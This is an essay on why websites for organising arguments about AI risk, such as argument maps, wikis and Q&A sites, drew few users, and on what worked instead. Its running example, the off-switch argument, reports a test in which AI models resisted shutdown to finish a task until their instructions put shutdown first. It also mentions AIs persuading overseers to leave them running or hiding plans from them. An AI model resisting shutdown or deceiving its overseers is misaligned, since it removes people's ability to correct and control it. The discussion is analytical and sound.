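# Why platforms for organising arguments about AI risk have struggled, and what worked instead

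## What these platforms were meant to do and how to judge them

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do very large harm, including human extinction. Many people have made separate arguments for and against worrying about it. Since about 2014, some of them have built websites to collect these arguments in one place. They have tried argument maps (diagrams or outlines that link each claim to the claims that support or oppose it), wikis (linked pages that many people can edit and that keep their past versions), sets of linked explanations, and question-and-answer sites. Most of these attracted few writers or few readers. People instead discussed AI risk mostly through forums, signed essays, courses and commissioned reports.

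Much of this happened in and around three groups. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning well and, increasingly, about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has long worked on how to keep very capable AI from doing harm.

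### The scattered arguments

In *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016), alexei and Eric B described the problems they hoped to fix with Arbital, a site for linked explanations that they helped build. A single debate went on in dozens of places, each with only some of the relevant claims. Anyone who arrived late had to get a summary from somebody, read the entire discussion, or work it out along the way. On LessWrong, regulars would tell new users to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, when they might have been missing only one concept.

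Three years later, the arguments had changed, but the newer ones had generally been set out in less detail. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared them with the older case, found above all in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The older case assumed that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. Several prominent people had since dropped that assumption, or worried about something else, such as misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski could not always tell which argument had persuaded which people. A newcomer could therefore read the fullest statement available and come away with a case that part of the field no longer relied on.

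Richard Ngo had the same problem as a writer. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) wrote that early work had become less relevant to modern machine learning and that recent work was "scattered and brief". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but as the report grew it became more and more a statement of his own views, so it partly added a new argument to the existing ones.

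Some of the best replies were also private. One commenter on Adamczewski's post guessed that it had already circulated as a Google Doc, and felt discouraged from commenting because their point might already have come up in a discussion that outsiders could not see. Ngo's report did circulate as a Google Doc. He later copied out most of the substantive comment threads, as he explains in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, though some may concern passages that are not in the public version.

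Research debt is the effort newcomers must spend because nobody has explained a field's ideas well. The term comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online machine-learning journal Distill. The essay argues that when writers put less effort into explaining, readers must put more into understanding. Suppose that N researchers want to follow one another's work. Each spends effort a writing one explanation and effort b understanding each of the other N − 1. One person's effort comes to roughly a + bN, and the whole group's to aN + bN², so doubling the number of researchers roughly quadruples the reading. Past some size, people stop trying to follow everybody and specialise, and the field fragments. Private documents also add to the debt, because some people have a much better digested version of an idea than anyone has published.

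Olah and Carter propose distillation, rewriting existing research so that it is shorter and easier to understand. They warn that good distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. One person cannot do it for a whole field, and in their view people without expertise cannot do it at all. They argue from experience and measured nothing, so the formula explains how debt could pile up quickly but not how much of it AI risk has. But if they are right about who can distill, every platform needs the same scarce people who are busy producing new research, and has to give them a reason to stop and explain existing work.

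In return, the platforms mostly promised one place to look. Arbital's builders wanted each topic to be discussed on a single, easily found page. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site started by the video-maker Rob Miles, was meant to be "a single resource" for beginners, sceptics and would-be researchers.

### One argument in four formats

A small example makes the formats easier to compare. People who hear about AI risk for the first time often ask why nobody could simply switch a dangerous system off. Officials at the British foreign ministry put the question to the writer of *Can't we just unplug it?*, for instance. Behind the usual answer lies a short argument:

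- Claim: An AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off.
  - Premise 1: Switching an AI off stops it from working towards its goal.
  - Premise 2: An AI that pursues a goal has reason to prevent whatever would stop it from reaching that goal.
  - Objection: AI models that resisted shutdown in one test stopped resisting when their instructions clearly put shutdown first. Muddled instructions explain the behaviour, and a wish to survive does not.
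    - Reply: The models resisted in order to finish a task, just as the premises predict. The clearer instructions changed what they were trying to do.

Instrumental convergence is the general idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. There are exceptions, and Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building one: an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The objection comes from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a study of a test environment designed by the research group Palisade. It examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. Once the instructions stated that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting, and the same wording also ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3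 and o4-mini.

The reply preserves the claim but narrows the practical worry. If one sentence of instruction is enough to make a model accept shutdown, the worry applies only to systems whose goals are harder to override with instructions. A test of three models from 2025 doesn't show how common those systems will be.

The indented list above is already a small argument map. It shows what the claim depends on, so if premise 1 is crossed out, a reader can see that the claim has lost its support. Whoever makes the map must also decide exactly what the objection is objecting to, which a writer of ordinary prose can leave unclear. The experiment might count against premise 2, or it might bear only on whether present-day models have goals of the relevant kind, leaving both premises intact. The list places it under the claim as a whole, which is the easiest choice. Among the AI-risk efforts, AI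 Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* comes close to this layout. It presents each argument as a series of short premises leading to a conclusion, with selected counterarguments underneath.

In a wiki, the same material becomes a paragraph that anybody may rewrite. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* page lists self-preservation as one of three aims that advanced AIs would probably share. One edit to the opening replaced "alleged" with "hypothesised", which slightly changed how much doubt it conveys. A more damaging edit removed the explanation that no agent can achieve anything in the future without first continuing to exist, which is more or less premise 1, and left only the list of aims. The page is also a tag page, which describes a topic and lists the forum posts filed under it, so readers who want the full argument can go on to those posts.

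A forum thread keeps the argument as a conversation. In *Why does advanced AI want not to be shut down*, a newcomer objects that an AI cannot know what it is like to be shut down, because nothing in its training contains that state, and adds that there must be some counterargument they have not heard. A commenter replies that people want AI assistants for tasks like planning a trip and booking the tickets and hotels, which takes some ability to form and carry out plans, and that instrumental convergence should apply once a system is a general agent of this kind. The thread preserves who said what and in which order, and the reply addresses this newcomer's confusion, which premises 1 and 2 would not have done. The next person with the same confusion has to find the thread or start another.

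A question-and-answer site starts from a reader's doubt. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* answers in four paragraphs and compares the AI to a parent who would resist being killed because a dead parent cannot protect a child. Premise 1 appears in a footnote, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. The closest the page comes to the experimental objection is also in a footnote, where the editors allow that some current language models might already accept correction but say the difficulty lies with powerful systems that pursue goals. The answer is quick to read, and most readers who arrive with the question probably need no more, but someone who wanted to dispute it would have trouble seeing which sentence to attack.

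None of these pages replaced the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* answers the question again and adds that an AI might persuade its overseers to leave it running.

### The efforts and their dates

The table covers sites that feature in the history of these formats, some of them broader than AI risk.

| Effort | Format | Start | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
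| LessWrong | Forum | March 2009, relaunched late 2017 | Running |
| LessWrong Wiki | Wiki | 2009 | Pages moved into LessWrong |
| Arbital | Linked explanations, later also pages for voting on claims | Work began January 2015, private test version at the end of that year | Discontinued 2017, pages on LessWrong since February 2025 |
| Distill | Journal of explanations of machine learning | 2016 | No volume since 2021 |
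| AI Alignment Forum | Forum for researchers | 2018 | Running |
| EA Forum wiki | Wiki and tag pages | 2021 | Online |
| AISafety.info | Questions and answers | Soft launch 2023 | Online in March 2026 |
| AI Impacts' ten arguments | Premises and counterarguments on a wiki | 2024 | Published |
| Longterm Wiki | Wiki that a language model drafts | By March 2026 | Online, experimental |

The dates for LessWrong come from the EA Forum's article on the site. The dates for Arbital come from its co-founder's memoir, *Arbital postmortem*, and the LessWrong team's notice, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. *Distill 2017*, a page in ML Anthology's index of machine-learning papers, lists the volumes of the journal Distill.

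### Yardsticks

Whether a site is still online, as shown in the last column of the table, is weak evidence of its success, because a useless site can stay online and a site that has shut down can still be influential. Four other measures are better, though they often give conflicting results.

One measure is the number of regular writers, meaning people who contribute most weeks rather than everyone who has opened an account. At its height, Arbital had about a dozen who each wrote a few pages a week, according to *Arbital postmortem*. That figure is useful context when a new project announces a few hundred sign-ups.

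Readership matters for reducing research debt because an explanation saves effort in proportion to how many people use it. Olah's average blog post drew over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved nearly 30 hours in total. Arbital at its height had roughly 50 to 200 readers a day, or 18,000 to 73,000 visits a year for the entire site. Readership measures reach but is a poor measure of merit. The LessWrong team, introducing its selection in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, judged that most of Arbital's writing on AI had fewer readers than it deserved.

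Platforms also need upkeep: somebody has to correct, update and host the material after it is written. Founders tend to budget for the writing and forget the upkeep. AISafety.com, a directory of courses, funders and events (separate from AISafety.info), publishes a minimum schedule, which Robertson sets out: a check for new events twice a week, a check of application deadlines every two weeks, sweeps of other pages every three months, and a review of one entire guide every six months. Arguments go out of date more slowly than lists of events, but the off-switch example still needed a new objection within months of the first reports of models resisting shutdown, and somebody has to notice such developments and edit the page. Forums also cost money to run. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, asked for about $2 million to get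 through the next year, a sum that also had to cover a conference campus and other projects.

The measure that bears most directly on a field's reasoning is whether other people cite the material or build on it, and citations by critics are good evidence of this. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a challenge to instrumental convergence by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes Bostrom's 2014 statement of the idea as a leading version. Thorstad was still arguing against an old text by a named author, which no community of editors keeps up to date. Reuse of software also counts. When LessWrong took over Arbital's pages in 2025, it also rebuilt several of Arbital's features, eight years after the site's own developers had stopped work.

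Websites often fail whatever their subject, and any judgment of a format has to allow for that. Before he agreed to build Arbital, its co-founder looked into earlier projects for mapping knowledge and found "a huge graveyard" of mostly hobby projects and a few that looked serious, basically all of them dead. One more failed wiki is therefore weak evidence that wikis are a poor format for AI risk. Forums also decline for reasons unrelated to their format. Habryka, who went on to lead the rebuilding of LessWrong, writes in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that its activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2016. He blames outdated software and a lack of dedicated moderators, neither of which is inherent to forums.

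Nobody has run a controlled comparison in which the same writers put the same arguments into two equally funded formats, then measured how many people read each and what they understood. The evidence comes from a handful of projects that differ in founders, funding, staff and year, and much of it was reported by the founders. It is also biased in favour of essays, because failed platforms leave behind a broken site and sometimes a postmortem, which makes them easier to count than essays that nobody read.

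## Breaking an argument into linked claims

The indented list of claims about the off switch follows a tradition older than the web. In 1970 the design theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, to help planning groups and government agencies keep track of their arguments. An introduction to the method on the blog Eight to Late (2014) connects it with Rittel's idea of a wicked problem, which people cannot define properly until they have tried some solutions. A council planning a ring road, for example, finds out what it wants from the road partly by arguing about routes.

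IBIS has three kinds of entry. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or objects to a position. The links have types too. The Electronic Labyrinth, an online guide to hypertext, lists links through which one entry responds to another, questions it, generalises it, specialises it or replaces it. In this notation the off-switch debate might look like this:

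- Issue: Can people rely on switching off an AI that becomes dangerous?
  - Position: Yes, as long as operators control the power supply.
    - Argument against: An AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off.
    - Argument for: AI models that resisted shutdown in one test stopped resisting when their instructions clearly put shutdown first.
  - Position: Only if designers build the AI to accept shutdown.
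    - Argument for: An AI built that way has no reason to interfere with the switch.

IBIS starts from a decision that somebody has to make, so the claim that headed the earlier list is now one argument among several. This helps in one respect, because whoever writes down the issue has to look for a second position, which raises the question of how to design the AI. But the two premises are gone. An IBIS argument attaches to a position, so anyone who wants to defend or attack an argument has to open a new issue ("Does an AI with almost any goal have reason to avoid being switched off?"), add "yes" and "no" as positions, and put the premises under "yes". A planning committee seldom argues in that much detail and may never notice the problem. In a dispute about AI risk, much of the disagreement can be two or three levels down, so the extra issues and positions accumulate.

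### From IBIS to Kialo

In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned IBIS into gIBIS, a program for Sun workstations that displayed the entries and links as a diagram. Compendium, a later tool from the same line of work, let users place a single entry in several maps, so a point from the minutes of a meeting could also appear in a list of tasks.

Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, wanted large crowds to build such maps online, and began developing the Deliberatorium in 2007. He describes its rules in an account for Management Innovation eXchange. Contributors split each comment into separate issues, ideas and arguments, then add each to the branch where it belongs. Anyone who disagrees with an entry must post a counterargument rather than rewrite the entry to weaken it. Only moderators can see a new post until one of them has checked that it follows the guidelines.

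Kialo, a company that dates from 2011, runs a much simpler version. A discussion starts from a thesis. Users add pros and cons beneath it, then pros and cons beneath those, and vote on how much each one matters. The off-switch argument fits easily:

- Thesis: An AI with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off.
  - Pro: Switching an AI off stops it from working towards its goal.
  - Pro: An AI that pursues a goal has reason to prevent whatever would stop it from reaching that goal.
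  - Con: AI models that resisted shutdown in one test stopped resisting when their instructions clearly put shutdown first.
    - Con: The models resisted in order to finish a task, and the clearer instructions changed the task.

The tree now includes the premises again, but as two separate pros, and neither supports the thesis by itself. If a reader refutes the first, the tree still shows the second as a pro, which suggests that half the case survives when none of it does. Some classroom software deals with this. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a notation in which claims that need each other share one bracket labelled "because", while independent reasons get a bracket each. This means that whoever makes the map has one more decision to make for every claim they add.

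### Where the maps break

Premise 2, that an AI has reason to prevent whatever would stop it from reaching its goal, also supports other conclusions, such as that an AI has reason to resist having its goal rewritten, or to hide its plans from overseers who would block them. In a tree, each entry has only one parent, so the mapper has to copy premise 2 under each conclusion. If someone posts a good objection under one copy, people reading the other copies won't see it. A graph solves this by letting one entry have many parents. Compendium's reusable entries worked this way, Arbital's claim pages gave each proposition a single address, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project also drew its claims as a graph. But readers can't go through a large graph from top to bottom like an outline, and an entry worded for one argument may fit another badly.

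Objections to an inference are harder to place than objections to a claim. Suppose a reader agrees that an AI has reason to avoid being switched off, but doesn't think it follows that operators can't rely on the switch, since the AI may have no way to stop them. The reader disputes only the step between the two claims, and most of these tools show that step as a line with nowhere to attach a comment. On Kialo the reader can vote that the argument has little impact, which records the doubt but not the reason for it. A careful mapper would write out the missing premise, "An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown will find a way to do so", and let the reader attack that. Exposing such premises is arguably the most useful thing that mapping does. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and a stubborn reader can still accept the added premise and deny that the conclusion follows. Lewis Carroll described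 this problem in 1895, in a dialogue where a tortoise keeps accepting the premises Achilles adds but won't accept the conclusion.

A word can also change its meaning from one box to the next. In premise 2, a goal is something that a system plans and acts to bring about. In the shutdown experiment, it may be only a task in the model's instructions. A person who reads both boxes under the same heading will assume that they concern the same thing, and may wrongly count the experiment as a refutation. The natural fix is to define the word, but a definition is neither a pro nor a con. A pro-and-con tree also has no obvious place for the remark that the hard case is a dangerous system nobody has realised they should switch off. That remark suggests that people are arguing about the wrong thesis, without supporting or opposing the thesis itself, and it may be more valuable than another pro.

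Somebody also has to decide which entries are duplicates. Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, for example, might restate premise 1, illustrate it, or make a separate argument by analogy. Comparing every pair of entries in a map of n entries takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about two million for 2,000 entries. In a well-ordered tree with ten branches at each level, a contributor avoids most of that work and reads about forty headings to find the right place. But if an entry is on the wrong branch, people who search in the right place won't find it and will post it again. Klein once tried software that suggested where a new post belonged, but disabled it because he was unhappy with its accuracy. But in *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) thinks that text embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings,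 can mostly automate the search for duplicates.

### What formalising costs the writer

Most of these repairs give the writer another decision to make. The computer scientists Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999) that users avoid or work around software that makes them spell out the structure of their thoughts, and have good reasons to.

One reason is the extra work. Someone posting a comment in a forum writes it and presses a button. To add the same comment to an IBIS map, they must split it into pieces, label each one as an issue, a position or an argument, find the right branch and choose a type of link. A comment with three points takes three classifications and three searches, while the writer is trying to think about the topic itself.

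People also know things they can't state on demand. A researcher may find an argument about shutdown unconvincing well before they can tell which premise is wrong. In ordinary prose, they can write that the step to real systems seems too quick, and a colleague may work out why. That doubt doesn't fit in an argument map, where each entry needs a type and a parent claim.

Structure can also come too early. The newcomer on LessWrong who objected that an AI cannot know what it is like to be shut down had not yet worked out what the objection was. It might have been a doubt about premise 2, a question about how models learn, or a confusion that one explanation would clear up. If a form had made the newcomer choose, they would probably have chosen wrongly, and later replies would have collected under the wrong heading. Moving a branch is awkward once other people have added entries to it. This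 is a particular difficulty for IBIS because its users begin by writing down the central question, even though Rittel meant it for problems where that question keeps changing.

Shipman and Marshall added that a structure which suits one person or task may not suit another. A government official might want the off-switch debate sorted by what to do, while a philosopher might want it sorted by which premise is in doubt. They suggested letting people write informally first and add structure gradually, with software proposing some of it. They drew on experience with several systems and ran no controlled comparison, so their paper explains well why people resist formalising but doesn't show how many contributors a given amount of it drives away.

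### Classrooms and meeting rooms

Mapping has worked best where somebody is paid to help with it. Most of the measured results come from teaching. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* (Davies, Barnett and van Gelder) reviews studies that tested university students and intelligence analysts before and after mapping courses. It estimates the gain from intensive courses at around 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the usual gain from a critical thinking course. That gain would lift a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 79th percentile of the original scores.

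That figure may be too high. Cullen and colleagues point out that many of the earlier studies had no control group, and that most relied on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has poor reliability and two versions that aren't equivalent. In some later studies, students also answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and the effects on those questions were only a third as large.

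Cullen and colleagues tested students with LSAT questions and compared them with a control group. A total of 105 first-year students at Princeton took a twelve-week seminar between 2013 and 2017, in classes of fifteen. In groups of two or three, they mapped arguments from real philosophy papers while three instructors walked round the room. They spent another five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received individual comments on them. Most of the 56 control students had wanted to join the seminar when it was full.

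Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while control students answered 0.5 more, an effect of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar group had started 1.5 questions behind, so some of its gain may be low scores moving back towards the average. Adjusting for starting scores leaves an advantage of 1.5 questions (confidence interval 0.67 to 2.34). In a separate comparison, a grader marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large lecture course without knowing who wrote each one. Of the seminar essays, 81% scored higher than the average lecture-course essay.

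That is a solid result for the course as a whole, but as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, how much of it comes from the diagrams is unknown, because the control students had no special training in analysing arguments. A seminar that spent the same hours on the same papers in prose, with the same three instructors, might have done nearly as well. Both bodies of work also concern people who make maps, so they don't show whether someone would learn more from reading a finished map of the AI-risk debate than from reading an essay.

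The best-known case from industry also involves making maps, but one person makes them for everybody. Conklin described it in a 2003 book chapter on dialogue mapping, his name for the practice. Environmental staff at Southern California Edison, an electricity company, used QuestMap, a commercial descendant of gIBIS, for about ten years. In a dialogue-mapping session, a trained facilitator listens to the meeting, types each contribution into a map on a shared screen and checks with the speaker that the entry is right. Everyone else just talks. Mapping still takes the extra work that Shipman and Marshall describe, but a practised person does it as part of their job. Conklin had helped to design and sell the software, and he had no comparison group. Still, a company seems unlikely to keep up useless maps for a decade. By then he and his collaborators were calling the approach "facilitated hypertext",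 as in the title of Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003), *Facilitated hypertext for collective sensemaking*.

Safety engineering is another industrial use. A safety case is a documented argument that a system, such as a railway signal or a reactor control, is safe enough to operate, and regulators in some industries require one. Emmet and Cleland (2002) built an editor for safety cases that combines diagrams with narrative text, so engineers can include definitions and qualifications that don't fit in the diagrams' boxes. Engineers who need a regulator's approval have a strong reason to put up with the notation.

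### The moderators' share of the work

The Deliberatorium used moderators to check posts, rather than a facilitator at a shared screen, and its trials give some idea of how much checking a crowd needs. In the first large trial, 220 master's students at the University of Naples spent three weeks debating Italy's use of biofuels and contributed nearly 2,000 posts. According to Klein, about two-thirds of posts had the right structure at first, rising to about 85% by the end. Most of the rest needed only a simple fix, such as relabelling an "idea" as a "pro". Subject experts judged the map remarkably comprehensive and well organised, and two part-time moderators were enough to support it.

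The two part-time moderators had to read nearly a hundred posts a day, and Klein's percentages imply that between 300 and 650 posts needed correcting. The users were engineering students taking part in an exercise at their own university, so they were probably more patient than most websites' users. In *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, Iandoli and Zollo (2010) report from a field test of the system that the map needed substantial moderation to stay well organised and to make users confident with the format. They also found a lot of communication outside the map, and suggest that people went elsewhere for the kind of conversation that the format inhibited.

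Forums create editing work too, usually after the discussion ends. Klein cites an Intel web forum where 300 people wrote 1,000 posts, which a team then spent over 160 hours summarising. The team found so few usable ideas that many of the ones it reported were its own. When Intel later tried the Deliberatorium on a different question, 73 volunteers produced an organised overview with little effort from a single moderator. The comparison isn't fair, because the two exercises differed in size and subject and Klein is describing his own system. But they do show that someone has to sort the material in either format, and a map's organisers have to find that person before the debate begins.

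A trial with supporters of Italy's Democratic Party came closer to a fair comparison. Participants proposed reforms to the electoral law, some in an ordinary comment forum and others in the Deliberatorium, as Klein, Spada and Paulson describe. The trial had ten moderators, according to Participedia, a database of experiments in public participation. The forum drew more activity and more ideas, and its users rated the collaboration more highly. Deliberatorium users looked at and rated one another's posts more, repeated themselves less and gave more arguments for each idea. How much the Deliberatorium reduced participation is uncertain, because *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, an earlier report by Spada, Klein and colleagues, found no significant difference in activity or in how many people stayed.

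That trade might well be worth making for AI risk, because the field has plenty of ideas and its bigger problems are repetition and unanswered arguments. But nobody can tell the readers of a public website which tool to use for three weeks, as a party or a university can tell its members.

### Poor software or too much formality

The Deliberatorium has faded since those trials. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Deliberatorium* (2021), a directory entry last edited in June 2023, lists the project as inactive, although Klein's page at MIT still offered access in 2026. Kialo has done far better. As of March 2026, Kialo Edu, the free version for schools that the company launched in 2019, advertised 5 million arguments, 200,000 classroom discussions and a staff of more than 60. In its June 2025 listing for Google's classroom software, the company claimed over a million users. The same month, Rutgers'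 *Canvas Release* (2025) announced that the university had added Kialo Edu to its course system. The usage figures are mostly the company's own, and they don't show how many people come back without a teacher telling them to.

Many people who build such tools blame the software for slow uptake. Klein admits that his interface has an "old world" feel, partly because of his limits as a programmer. In *Argumentation.io*, Surovell (2023) says he thinks argument mapping is about twice as effective as other ways of teaching critical thinking. He regrets that obstacles keep philosophy teachers from adopting it, and offers a more accessible app. Design clearly matters. In one two-week field experiment, the program led users through other people's arguments as a dialogue, and they added 255 statements without needing expertise in formal argumentation.

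Kialo is the best test of whether clumsy software was the main obstacle, since it has had money, staff and fifteen years. If it was, we would expect a polished, free tool to have drawn in the people who argue about AI risk for pleasure or for a living, but they stayed with forums and essays. Kialo did spread in schools, where a teacher sets the exercise and sorts out the confusion. This fits the view that formalising arguments is the larger obstacle. So does the conversation outside the Deliberatorium's map, which a better interface might have reduced but probably not ended. Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2021), who reviewed the design of platforms for mass deliberation, also note that argument maps restrict social interaction and take time to learn.

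But formality doesn't put everyone off. *The Medium is the Message* reports a trial in which Klein assigned more than 400 people to an unmoderated forum and a similar number to an unmoderated map, and asked them to discuss newspaper articles. The forum group wrote 915 posts and the map group 812, so people who have agreed to take part will post to a map almost as readily as to a forum, at least when each writes only about two posts. The map posts were less toxic, averaging 0.14 against 0.19 on an automated scale from 0 to 1. Klein was measuring toxicity, and the trial doesn't show whether people put their posts in the right places or would have returned the following month.

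The two explanations also overlap, because Kialo is easy largely because it has less notation. Nearly all the classifying users do is to choose between pro and con. They can't bracket two premises together or dispute an inference, and those features would help most with an argument like the one about the off switch. A richer notation would restore them, but would need a teacher, facilitator or moderator to keep it in order. Language models may take over part of that job, and *BCause* (2025) describes a system in which people and AI build the map together. Most AI-risk projects began without anyone in that role and relied on volunteers to classify their own thoughts for readers the projects did not yet have.

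## Adding probabilities to an argument map

A pro-and-con tree shows that the off-switch argument depends on a premise about goals, but it doesn't show how likely the premise is or how much weaker the conclusion would be without it. Several people have tried to add this information to maps of AI risk. A reader who doubted one claim could then lower its probability and see how much the estimated chance of catastrophe fell.

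### A diagram of cruxes

The most ambitious of these attempts grew out of a diagram without numbers in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram mapped the cruxes of the debate, which are claims where changing your mind would also change your conclusion. It left out premises that most people in AI safety already accepted, since those could not explain why researchers disagreed.

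The boxes hold questions, such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with goals, or whether its abilities will jump suddenly. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead to other questions, ways things could go wrong and kinds of research. Someone who expects an agent whose failures are very hard to notice in time will follow the arrows towards something close to mathematical proof that the system is safe, while expecting a loose collection of AI services gives more reason to plan on correcting mistakes along the way. Unlike an entry on Kialo, a box can have several parents. Cottier and Shah wrote their reasoning beside some of the arrows, so readers can object to a step as well as to a claim.

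The arrows stand for loose evidential relations, which are hard to calculate with. They don't show how strongly one answer favours another, or what to conclude when two arrows pull in opposite directions. In 2021 a reader started to rebuild the diagram in belief-network software and found that arrows seemed to be missing. For example, no arrow linked better AI services to people's ability to correct course, although good tools would presumably help. One author had already explained that weaker connections didn't fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving them out is sensible in a picture, but in a calculation a missing arrow means that one thing has no direct bearing on the other. When asked about an arrow that did appear, the same author was no longer certain, after only a few months, why it was there.

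### From drawing to software

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to extend the diagram and make it computable. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and grants and volunteers supported the project after that.

The team described its map in eight posts, collected as *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The map consists of modules, each a smaller map. Some cover inputs such as progress in hardware and neuroscience, or evidence about intelligence from human evolution. These feed modules on how people might build human-level AI, how suddenly its abilities might then grow, and whether training might produce systems that pursue goals of their own. Another module covers what different kinds of safety research could achieve. The arrows end at two kinds of disaster.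 In one, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control.

The team built all this in Analytica, commercial software for decision models. An arrow from A to B means learning about A should change your estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. A claim that matters in several places has one original and linked copies elsewhere, which avoids the problems that duplicated premises cause in trees. But the free version of Analytica can edit only small models, so anyone who wanted to change the whole map needed an expensive licence. At first, the team also shared the model only privately.

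The team planned a second stage, in which they would collect probabilities from experts and run Monte Carlo simulations. In each run, a computer draws a value for every uncertain item and works out what follows. After many runs, it counts how often each disaster happened. Users would be able to replace the experts' figures with their own. A funder might then ask how much more a line of safety research would be worth if hardware improved faster than expected.

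This stage didn't get far. Manheim and his colleagues first wanted to know whether experts used terms in the same way, because a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is of little use if each respondent has a different machine in mind. They borrowed pile sorting from anthropology, a method in which participants group cards labelled with terms from the field and explain their choices aloud. When they described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results. They had also built a dashboard for entering numbers. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an initial implementation that can take in probabilities, so the map was still the main product at that point.

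### Why not one large network

A Bayesian network is the standard way to attach probabilities to a graph of claims. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the claims it directly depends on. For example, whether operators manage to switch off a dangerous AI might depend on whether the AI tries to stop them, whether it is able to, and whether they notice the danger in time. Each of these three can be true or false, so somebody has to supply a probability for each of eight combinations.

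In general, a yes-or-no claim with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, so a claim with ten parents needs 1,024. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours for that single claim. If each parent could be low, medium or high instead, the claim would need 59,049 probabilities.

Manheim gave this problem as a reason for not using a large Bayesian network. One common shortcut assumes that each parent contributes independently, which cuts 1,024 numbers to about eleven, but it would misrepresent premises that work only together, like those of the off-switch argument. Manheim thought the clever ways around the problem were complicated and outside his team's expertise. He also objected that these networks require firm assumptions about which claims are independent, and that large parts need redoing if one assumption turns out to be wrong. Most of the software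 also handled clusters of claims badly, and as far as he knew, none of it let users leave parts undefined until later.

Analytica let the team write a formula where a Bayesian network would need a table, and use quantities such as growth rates as well as yes-or-no claims. But it mostly calculates in the direction of the arrows, so the team gave up the ability to work back from an effect to its causes, which matters in this debate. In a Bayesian network, someone who learns that an AI has caused a serious accident can enter that fact and see every related probability change, including those of the accident's possible causes.

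### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed far fewer numbers because he followed a single path through the possibilities. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them carry out those plans. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that all earlier premises are true.

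| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
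| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's published figure of about 5% is therefore correct. A full network in which each premise could depend on all the earlier ones would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities. He needed six because he ignored every branch on which a premise fails. A few of those branches also end in catastrophe, for instance if somebody with no strong incentive builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity. The 5% is a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

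He didn't put much weight on the exact number. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His note about the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered.

Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, with a median of about 3%. The lowest was 0.00002%, from Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI.

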